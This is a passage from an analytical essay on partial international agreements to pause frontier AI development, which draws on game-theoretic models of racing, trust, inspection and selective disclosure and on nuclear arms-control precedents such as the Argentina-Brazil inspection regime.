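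A made-up example shows why this second secret matters. Suppose that attacking an armed state does the big power 5 more units of harm than attacking an unarmed one. Leaving the weapons alone does it 1 unit of harm if their owner is normal and 21 if the owner is crazy. The big power thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the owner is crazy, so the average harm is 3. It will attack a state that it knows is unarmed whenever it has anything to gain. It will attack a state that it knows is armed only if the gain is above 2 (5 minus 3), so the weapons deter some attacks. If it thinks there is an even chance that the state is armed, the gain has to be above 1, so doubt alone also deters some attacks. But if it takes the display of weapons as proof that their owner is crazy, it will attack even if it would otherwise lose up to 16 by doing so.

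An armed state may therefore keep quiet to avoid looking dangerous, and its silence protects unarmed states that keep quiet too. Baliga and Sjöström call this protection "deterrence by doubt". *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists three ways a country without nuclear weapons can use its nuclear programme to deter others: creating doubt, threatening to build weapons, and threatening to retaliate later. Baliga and Sjöström's game always has an equilibrium in which the small power reveals nothing, whatever it has. The big power then learns nothing from a refusal, because every type of small power would have refused. The game also always has an equilibrium in which the small power reveals everything. If the big power had less to fear from weapons in the wrong hands, full disclosure would be the only outcome, as Grossman's argument implies.

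States with weapons and states without them have refused inspection or left doubts in place. Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and Baliga and Sjöström think he chose ambiguity both times. When he told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought that would encourage his enemies to attack. South Africa refused international inspection of its reactors while it was building nuclear weapons. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. The refusal made the United States suspicious enough to embargo nuclear fuel, but other governments didn't realise how far the programme had got.

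Emery-Xu and colleagues also use South Africa to argue that secrecy can prevent a race between close rivals. The case seems to be weak evidence for this because they class South Africa as close behind a capable leader, although both superpowers were decades ahead and none of South Africa's neighbours had a nuclear weapons programme to speed up.

C may also refuse for more ordinary reasons. It may object to the cap, or the transparency-security trade-off may lead it to refuse even if it is hiding no violation. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control across modern weapons technologies, finds strong support for the idea that this trade-off shapes cooperation.

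How much a refusal should change the members' minds depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that C has an advanced secret programme, and that a state with such a programme would refuse inspection 95 per cent of the time. If inspection exposes so much that 70 per cent of innocent states would also refuse, C's refusal raises the members' estimate only to 37 per cent. If it exposes so little that only 10 per cent of them would refuse, the estimate rises to 80 per cent. These numbers are hypothetical, but members could probably learn more from C's answer if they first offered a narrow inspection that exposed little and didn't require C to accept the cap.

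Asking for inspections can also do harm, however. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the big power can't promise to leave alone a state that inspectors find unarmed, so a small power that expects inspection has a stronger reason to arm first. A tough message that triggers inspections always increases the risk that the small power acquires weapons. For some values of the model's parameters, both powers do better if it remains unclear whether the small power is armed. But Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, compare a model with verification to one without it and find that deterrence by doubt is the best outcome for both sides only under limited conditions. In other circumstances, they find, ambiguity leads to arming and conflict.

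## What an outsider gains when members slow down

When A and B hold back, C has more room for testing but also a better chance of winning, so it may decide to compete even if it had no hope before. C may also have less to copy, because members that have stopped advancing make fewer discoveries.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on where C starts. As in the earlier example with one visible member, a strong outsider may use the extra room to be careful, while a weaker one may gamble. Relief should matter more if C fears an accident much more than defeat, and temptation should matter more if C thinks the two are almost equally bad. How C makes progress also matters. An outsider that relies on the members' discoveries will slow down when they do, but one with strong research of its own will keep going.

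### How fast an outsider closes the gap

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between a leader and a follower. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The second half of the scale takes only about three months, because better systems speed up research and the supply of compute (chips, data centres and electricity) keeps growing.

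The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is knowledge that spreads from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between the two. It therefore contributes a lot when the follower is far behind and almost nothing when the follower has nearly caught up. If the leader halts and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up after T months:

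T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Here G is the gap when the leader halts, a is the distance the follower covers each month through its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose a follower is 100 units behind the leader and advances 16.7 units a month, which puts it six months behind. If 3.4 of those units come from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion, it needs 12 months rather than six to catch a leader that has halted. It closes the first half of the gap in just under four months, but the second half takes just over eight because it has less and less to copy.

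Gan's main scenario has similar numbers but lets research accelerate over time. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan inferred the 81 per cent rather than measuring it, by taking the six months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and working out how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the constant-speed version, with the same catch-up time, a lead of four months would imply a share of 94 per cent, and a lead of eight months would imply 58 per cent. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch the leader in six months. Members that overestimate how much C copies from them will therefore overestimate how long they can stop.

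### How slowly a leader can go

A leader that slows but doesn't stop stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example above, that speed is 3.4 units a month, about a fifth of the leader's original pace. At 5 units a month the leader stays ahead, but the gap shrinks towards 12 units. If the leader then halted, the follower could catch up in about three months. A government could therefore truthfully claim to be ahead after losing most of its time to react.

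In the main scenario, the leader has to devote only about 0.86 per cent of its compute to capability research to stay ahead, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. This is partly because the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full pace at the same capability and date. The model also assumes diminishing returns, so cutting research compute by three quarters only halves the leader's speed. If the leader went down to 0.5 per cent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

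An outsider that overtakes a paused leader can still lose. If the leader waited for 36 months while the follower raced, the follower would go ahead and then have nobody to copy. The leader would restart with the compute it had accumulated and still finish first, in month 39.6. The leader's restraint gives this outsider a temporary lead, which is worth having only if the outsider can use it before the leader recovers. An outsider with stronger research of its own might keep the lead.

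### What a lone pause does to the risk of catastrophe

Gan also simulates the probability that either programme causes a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI. Both using a capable system and training a stronger one create danger, and safety research reduces the danger from each. The follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. The middle column of the table assumes that all danger ends when either country reaches the top of the capability scale. The last column assumes that each programme stays dangerous until it reaches the top itself.

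| Scenario | Catastrophe if the first finisher ends all danger | Catastrophe if both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| The leader limits research to 5% of its compute | 41% | 86% |
| The leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| The leader's researchers use only older models | 87% | 97% |

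A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with its research compute moved to safety work, lowers the probability from 80 to 29 per cent in the middle column. If the follower paused for those 12 months too, the probability would be only slightly lower, at 27 per cent. The leader's pause works almost as well alone largely because of its timing. The pause comes at the start of the 18 months, and the follower needs all of it to reach the point where the leader stopped. Gan assumes that the follower's programme can't cause a catastrophe before it reaches that point, so its racing during the pause adds no immediate danger.

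The bigger advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer. A leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months lets the follower overtake it, whereas both countries could pause for 24 months and bring the probability down to 7 per cent. Better secrecy would also give a lone leader more time. If secrecy halved the rate of diffusion, the leader could pause for about 15 months and reduce the probability to 18 per cent.

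Two limits that a government might place on its own laboratories raise the global probability of catastrophe when a follower is racing. The first is a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows development whenever the danger would otherwise exceed it. The second is a lag that makes researchers work with models some months old. Leaving the follower aside, the ceiling lowers the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65 per cent, and the lag lowers it to 68 per cent. But with the follower racing, the global probability rises from 80 per cent to 97 per cent under the ceiling and 87 per cent under the lag. Both limits slow the leader mainly near the end, when systems are most capable, and the follower catches up at that stage. Its contribution to the global probability rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag.

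A steady limit does better, with a probability of 41 per cent, if the leader puts 5 per cent of its compute into capability research and 25 per cent into safety throughout. But the limit can be too strict. If the leader put only 0.85 per cent into research, with the same safety effort, it would barely keep its lead to the finish, and the probability would be 67 per cent, nearly all of it from the follower.

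The low figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps through some defensive intervention. Gan doesn't derive this from the model. Without the assumption, a lone 12-month pause hardly helps, and even a 24-month mutual pause leaves a probability of 79 per cent because the follower still completes its dangerous development afterwards. The follower's safety work then matters far more. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, a lone pause would leave a probability of 62 per cent instead of 94. If it kept its slower programme but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the figure would be 47 per cent.

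These percentages illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which reflects that group's judgement. If development took 36 months at full speed, the best lone pause would leave a probability of 49 per cent instead of 29. The point about timing seems more likely to hold generally, because when members slow down late, a racing outsider has more to copy and more dangerous systems to build.

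### When a laggard takes the gamble

In Gan's simulations, the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, so the results can't show whether restraint makes an outsider more or less reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* treats recklessness as a choice. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology, partly by luck, and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker version it understands better. Once it has fully mastered the technology, deployment is safe.

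In a simplified, made-up example, the laggard's decision depends on how bad defeat would be and how likely it is to win. Suppose that deploying now gives it a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which would do it 1 unit of harm. If neither happens, or if it waits, it will lose the race. When defeat does 0.8 units of harm, deploying has an expected harm of 0.58, so the laggard deploys. When defeat does only 0.2 units, deploying has an expected harm of 0.22, so waiting is slightly better. The laggard would also wait if defeat did 0.8 units of harm but its technology was so poor that it had only a 2 per cent chance of winning.

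The full model has a similar pattern. Write e for enmity (the cost of defeat) and q for the chance that an attempt with the less advanced technology ends the race, whether by winning or by causing a disaster. For certain ranges of the other parameters, the product e × q determines when the race is most dangerous:

- If e × q is very low, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
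- At intermediate values, the laggard waits while it is behind but deploys if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.
- Above a threshold, the laggard deploys even while it is behind. The risk falls if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely.

If the members' restraint lets C catch up, the race might therefore become safer when C is hostile and fairly capable, but more dangerous when C previously didn't gamble because it was too weak or cared too little about losing. The model fits a real pause only loosely, because its states can delay deployment but can't slow their research.

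If a hostile laggard is likely to gamble, the leader also sometimes deploys early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Members could therefore find it hardest to slow down when facing the outsiders most likely to be reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe consider whether other countries should help such a laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They caution that reducing enmity may work better than either.

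Giving an outsider safety knowledge is also less straightforward than in Gan's simulations, because a state may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most capable versions if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, both can hold off unless the laggard catches up, and they then deploy only the safer version. Cutting the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, although larger improvements reduce the overall risk. These results come from a preliminary November 2022 draft that focuses on the least risky equilibrium in each case, so real rivals could do worse.

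### Whether a pause removes the reason to go first

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that voluntary pauses in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks, are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs of the race unchanged. The paper assumes that the first of two rival states to deploy AGI takes almost everything, and that a catastrophe hurts both states equally, whichever one causes it.

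Suppose AGI is worth 40 to the first state to deploy it and costs 10 to deploy. It has an 80 per cent chance of working safely, and a failure does 200 in damage to each state. Deploying then has an expected value of −18, which is the expected benefit of 32 minus 40 in expected damage and the deployment cost of 10. Letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −40, because the state faces the same expected damage with no benefit or deployment cost. Each state would rather go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Doubling the damage from a failure lowers both values by 40, so it doesn't change the preference.

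Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 12.5, where going first becomes better than going second, to 62.5, where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper limit, so the region gets wider.

The argument assumes that the rival will deploy if the first state doesn't. If C is confident that A and B will wait, not deploying is worth roughly zero to C rather than −40, so deploying at −18 is a mistake. Tan accepts a similar point, that a state can go back to weighing ordinary costs and benefits if reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. Tan also discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the cost of a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. According to Tan, the results differ because the RAND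 study covers the decision whether to start racing, while the suicide region applies once a race is under way.

Under partial participation, the agreement can reassure the outsider, C, about members A and B, but it can't reassure them about C. It could therefore remove C's reason to hurry but not the members'. C's reassurance may not last. Tan expects that a laggard that sees its rival close to deployment may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Members that paused just short of a usable system would probably reassure C much less than members that paused early.

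Members may feel extra pressure to deploy first if they think C is careless. Tan calls this pressure the saviour premium. Suppose a member's system has an 80 per cent chance of working safely and C's has only 60 per cent. Letting C go first then has an expected value of −80 for the member, while deploying first has an expected value of −50 even if the prize is worth nothing. The leader in *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly deploys early to stop a reckless laggard from deploying first.

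### Whether racing serves a state's interest

Tan's conclusion holds only if second place is worth almost nothing. If the second state received half the prize, neither would have a reason to pre-empt the other, however large the prize was. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that first place would be so decisive and argue that racing is against a state's own interest. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and revise them in three steps.

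| Outcome for one state | Supporters' view | Racing is more dangerous | A lead is less decisive | Cooperation brings more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers only rank the outcomes. Supporters think a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of a mutual race because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including an AI takeover, deliberate misuse, preventive war and a gradual loss of human influence. Getting AI systems to do what their operators intend would by itself prevent only the takeover. Racing also makes safety research less useful, since discovering that a system is dangerous helps little if the race keeps the state from stopping. But lowering the value of a mutual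 race doesn't change the ranking, so greater danger alone doesn't remove the incentive to race. Tan reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument.

The second step lowers the value of racing alone. A state may need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and such a lead is hard to keep if they can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. If AI started improving itself, a small lead might quickly become a large one, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid improvement would also make it harder for any state to stay in control. The third step raises the value of mutual restraint, because cooperation could bring joint safety work and reduce the risk of war. C would now prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, but only if it expected the members to comply.

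Members of a partial agreement still do better by racing if the outsider races anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do when its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They expect restraint to make rivals less likely to race, since racing persuades others that they have to race too. In July 2025 they argued that no real AGI race was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers were still moving between countries. Official language was already more competitive, with "Winning the Race" in the title of the US government's AI plan.

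A member might reasonably hold back even while an outsider races, if joining the race would add enough to the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which could make a mutual race worse than holding back alone. This cannot happen in Tan's basic model because the chance of catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys. In Gan's simulations, the leader's restraint can greatly reduce the danger while the follower races, but only if the first country to finish can make the other's programme safe or stop it.

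## When rivals can rely on each other's restraint

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two rival states does better by racing whatever the other does, so a state with proof that its rival has stopped would still race and expect an easier win. In an assurance game, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it doubts that the other will. The final payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument form an assurance game. Rivals reach mutual assurance when each has enough evidence of the other's restraint to prefer holding back too.

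Political scientists also call the assurance game a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that a hunter who prefers the stag might still leave because he fears that another hunter has misunderstood the plan, will lose control at the sight of a rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the group. If he voices this fear, the others become more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave too.

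### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back or race, with these made-up payoffs:

| Outcome for one state | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that a state assigns to its rival holding back. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so a state holds back only if p is at least 2/3. If it thinks the chances are even, it expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing. Two states that both want mutual restraint would therefore race if each thought the chances were even. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better at every value of p, so more trust would not lead a state to hold back.

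Now add inspectors who have an even chance of catching a one-sided race in time for the other state to respond, which turns it into a mutual race. A state that holds back alone now gets 1 on average instead of 0, and one that races alone gets 2.5 instead of 3. The threshold falls from 2/3 to 0.4. More generally, if d is the probability of timely detection:

p = 2(1 − d) / (3 − d)

If the chance of detection before the response window closes is 80 per cent (d = 0.8), a state needs to see only an 18 per cent chance that its rival will show restraint.

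Detection can also turn the prisoner's dilemma above into an assurance game. With inspectors, racing alone is worth 5 − 3d, which is less than 4 when d is more than 1/3. At d = 1/2 the states still need a trust of 2/3, so inspections make restraint possible but not certain. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, similarly counts the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the things that affect whether states cooperate.

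It isn't clear which of these games the leading AI states are in. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, suggests that both would want warning of each other's large training runs if neither expected a small lead to last. If a lead could bring lasting dominance, the leader would lose by giving warning, although a laggard might welcome it. Official statements don't settle the matter. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, quote US vice-president JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause too. They present this as a problem of assurance, but a government that intended to race anyway could give the same answer.

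### Jervis on the security dilemma

Cooperation is harder for states than for Rousseau's hunters. Jervis points out that a government can't bind its successors, so a rival that is content today may want something different in ten years. He also describes the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any country's coast and cut off its colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

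A government may also overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured a British railway. If both built, Britain would be no better off than before and would have spent a lot of money. As Jervis notes, the memorandum never mentioned that neither might build.

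Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. In the table, being exploited means holding back alone, which is worth 0. If it were worth 1 instead, the threshold without inspectors would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. If it were worth −4, the threshold would rise to 0.86. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because, as an island, it could respond after an enemy had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and couldn't wait that long.

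The same issue divided Americans over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. In an AI agreement, a member that keeps its chips and researchers during a pause can restart if others cheat, so it has less to fear from cheating than a member that has dismantled its data centres.

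Jervis therefore suggests that a state may benefit from making its rival less vulnerable. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. He also recommends inspection and breaking a large bargain into small exchanges so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. But he warns that even perfect inspection can't guarantee a rival's future intentions. A state can also mistake an aggressive rival for a fearful one. British leaders treated Hitler as an insecure defender of the existing order, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

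Jervis's account also applies to states that form a pact without their rival. During the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression and suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it had a guilty conscience. Jervis uses the exchange to show how easily a government assumes that others know its intentions are peaceful. A and B could make the same mistake if they took C's objections to their agreement as proof that C was planning to exploit it.

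### Kydd on costly reassurance

A promise to hold back is weak evidence of a state's intentions because a state that planned to cheat would make the same promise. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asks when states can reassure each other through actions that would put a cheat at a disadvantage. He defines trust as one state's belief that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

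An original example shows why the size of such a risk matters. Suppose that each state has either the assurance payoffs or the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the table, and only the state itself knows which. A state with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs is an exploiter. Each state believes there is a 45 per cent chance that the other has assurance payoffs. A single agreement needs a chance of 2/3, so the states split the agreement into two stages with half of the stakes in each, and start the second only if both complied with the first.

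A state with assurance payoffs now expects about 2.35 if it complies with the first stage and 2.23 if it races, so it complies. An exploiter expects 2.68 if it races immediately and 2.58 if it complies first and cheats later, so it races immediately and reveals that it is an exploiter. If both states are trustworthy, both comply in the first stage, and each can then safely hold back in the second.

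This works only if the first stage is the right size. If it covered a tenth of the stakes, an exploiter would comply and then cheat in the second stage. If it covered four-fifths, a trustworthy state would find it too dangerous. When trust starts below about 0.29, no first stage is both large enough to expose exploiters and safe enough for trustworthy states. Jervis's small exchanges limit what a state can lose, but by this reasoning they can also be too small to reveal much about a rival, as with a six-month cap that hardly affects anybody's plans.

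Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its effects, which suggests that people respond to costly signals roughly as the theory predicts. It is less clear how far this applies to governments, which have to persuade their own armed forces and legislatures as well as a rival.

An outsider can send a costly signal without joining an agreement. For instance, C might halt the construction of a large data centre that foreign satellites can see. A and B would learn something about C's plans, though less than they would from inspection, since C could be training models elsewhere.

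### A third rival, inside or outside

Trust is harder to sustain among three states than between two. In the assurance game without detection, suppose that a state benefits from holding back only if all the others do too. If A assigns an independent probability of 0.8 to each of B and C holding back, the chance that both do is 0.64. That is just below the 2/3 A needs to cooperate, so it races, although it would have cooperated with either of them alone. To cooperate, A would need to assign a probability of about 0.82 to each rival's restraint, or about 0.92 if it had five rivals.

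The result depends on the assumption that B and C decide independently. If each would hold back whenever the other did, the chance that both do so could be as high as 0.8, and A would join them. But doubts can spread in the same way. A may trust B's intentions and still expect B to race because B doesn't trust C.

Suppose C is outside the agreement and certain to race. If restraint benefits A and B only when all three hold back, A and B would race however much they trusted each other. But this condition holds only if C is strong enough to undo what A and B gain by their restraint. A less capable outsider might take away only part of that gain.

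Suppose C's racing lowers the value of mutual restraint between A and B but leaves their other payoffs unchanged. The table shows how much trust A and B would need in each other.

| Value to each of A and B if both hold back | Trust needed without detection | Trust needed with a 50% chance of timely detection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (C has no effect) | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
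| 2.5 | Restraint never pays | 1.00 |

Without inspectors, A and B can tolerate an outsider that takes away half a point, but they would need complete confidence in each other to tolerate one that takes away a whole point. With inspectors, a trust of 0.67 would be enough in that case. A and B learn nothing about C by inspecting each other, but inspection can still help them tolerate C's refusal because they have less reason to worry about each other.

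C's racing can also do harm without affecting the agreement. Suppose C's careless programme has the same chance of causing a global accident whether A and B race or not. The risk lowers all their payoffs by the same amount, so the trust they need doesn't change. C undermines the agreement when its racing makes restraint worse compared with racing, mainly by letting C overtake the states that hold back. The danger of being overtaken would probably grow as C caught up, so A and B might find restraint attractive at first and much less so later.

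### What inspection gives away

The calculations so far leave out the drawbacks of inspection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, as summarised by Daley, argue that the trade-off between transparency and security is a main reason why arms control is so rare. Access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites and spying aren't enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

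A large data centre is such a place. The same chips may train a commercial product one week and analyse intelligence the next. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed under a cap might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. Daley points out that the answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add that inspectors might learn about the building's security systems. If this exposure makes mutual restraint less valuable, members need more trust in each other, just as they do when C races in the table above.

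The 1963 dispute over a complete ban on nuclear tests shows how the two concerns can conflict. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three. Inspections would have given assurance, but they also created opportunities for espionage. The two governments also disagreed about other matters, and they eventually signed a treaty that left out underground tests. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical calculations.

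The main technical response is selective disclosure, which means confirming one narrow claim while keeping everything else secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that allows states to deploy a powerful model widely only after evaluating its risks to international security. In principle, a rival could check that the evaluation had taken place without receiving a copy of the model.

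The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent. It lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the aircraft may carry only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before takeoff or supply its own, so it has some control over what the visitors can see.

AI chips could enforce part of an agreement themselves. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a design, which Ammann helped to develop, in which a secure processor monitors the information going in and out of a chip. The processor would block a computation that broke the agreed rules, such as a training run above a cap, and disable the chip if somebody tampered with it. Because the checks take place on the chip, its owner wouldn't have to send records of its work to a rival. If the design worked, it would prevent a one-sided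 race on those chips, whereas an inspector can only report one. It wouldn't restrain an outsider that made its own chips without the processor.

Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state might use one to prove that a model met an agreed safety standard. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse concede that such proofs require so much computation that, without a breakthrough, they will suit only fairly narrow uses in AI.

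Selective disclosure has two serious difficulties. First, a rival that helps design the system might hide a weakness in it and later use that weakness to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in the open and paying people to find its flaws. Second, a long series of narrow reports that each look harmless might together show, for example, how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements. The rival can also keep the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley says that researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but that this doesn't show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

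Daley expects these problems to worsen one another. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analytical tools may not break the cycle, since they help a rival spy as well as verify compliance. He recommends that states test what each method can detect and what it leaks before their negotiating positions harden.

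Joint work of this kind has some support. Leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to back tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In November the Safe AI Forum published a paper whose twelve authors include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong and the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that the two countries could check. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how to develop methods that both countries would trust.

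This reply to Coe and Vaynman is modest and does not claim to have solved the problem. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity, and finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. Their collaboration shows that researchers from rival countries can discuss verification in some detail, but it is weaker evidence about what the two governments would let each other see.

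### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil set up mutual inspections before either had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They were regional rivals, and for several years in the 1970s and early 1980s both had military governments. Each was developing uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and each had plants that international inspectors didn't visit.

Relations began to improve well before any inspections. Argentina and Brazil settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Before Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, it told Brazil privately, and Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987. By then both countries had civilian governments. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil had issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy in 1985, and in 1987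 and 1988 they visited each other's enrichment plants.

Argentina and Brazil later added formal inspections. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint inspection agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and ABACC's inspectors check the declarations against what they find. Inspectors from each country work in the other. In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that took effect in 1994. Argentina joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil joined in 1998.

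This order fits Kydd's account fairly well. Showing a rival the inside of a formerly secret plant carried some risk, and a government planning a bomb would have had more to lose. Each visit made the next step easier to accept. The two countries also found ways to protect some secrets. In 2004, Brazil refused to let the IAEA see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant in full, and the two sides agreed on a procedure that kept parts of them hidden. The inspectors needed to account for the uranium, which didn't require knowing exactly how the centrifuges worked.

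Much of the trust between the two countries came before inspection, so inspection did not create all of it. Their civilian governments had other reasons to cooperate, including wanting to control their armed forces and obtain foreign technology. Neither country had a bomb to give up, and it is still disputed how seriously either had wanted one.

The case also provides little evidence about rivals that stay outside an agreement. No third country in the region was close to building a nuclear weapon, so Argentina and Brazil didn't have to consider whether their restraint would let another country overtake them. Their inspectors could also measure uranium, whereas computations leave no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out.

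## How much inspection a pact needs, and how long it can last

The trust calculations for the assurance game used a given chance of timely detection and left out the cost of inspection. Gan drops both simplifications in a game between two states considering a joint pause. Gan uses the game to examine how much inspection the pause needs, whether the states would pay for it, and how long the arrangement could last.

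Gan offers this as a test for proposals such as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts in *AI 2040*. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

### Four outcomes and their payoffs

In Gan's model, a leader and a follower each decide whether to pause or to advance in secret. Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and of full strategic control at 4, and assumes the two states share control equally if both pause or both advance. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither state advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Each payoff is the chance of survival times the value of surviving, minus the cost.

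| Outcome for one state | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (both pause) | 0.9 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
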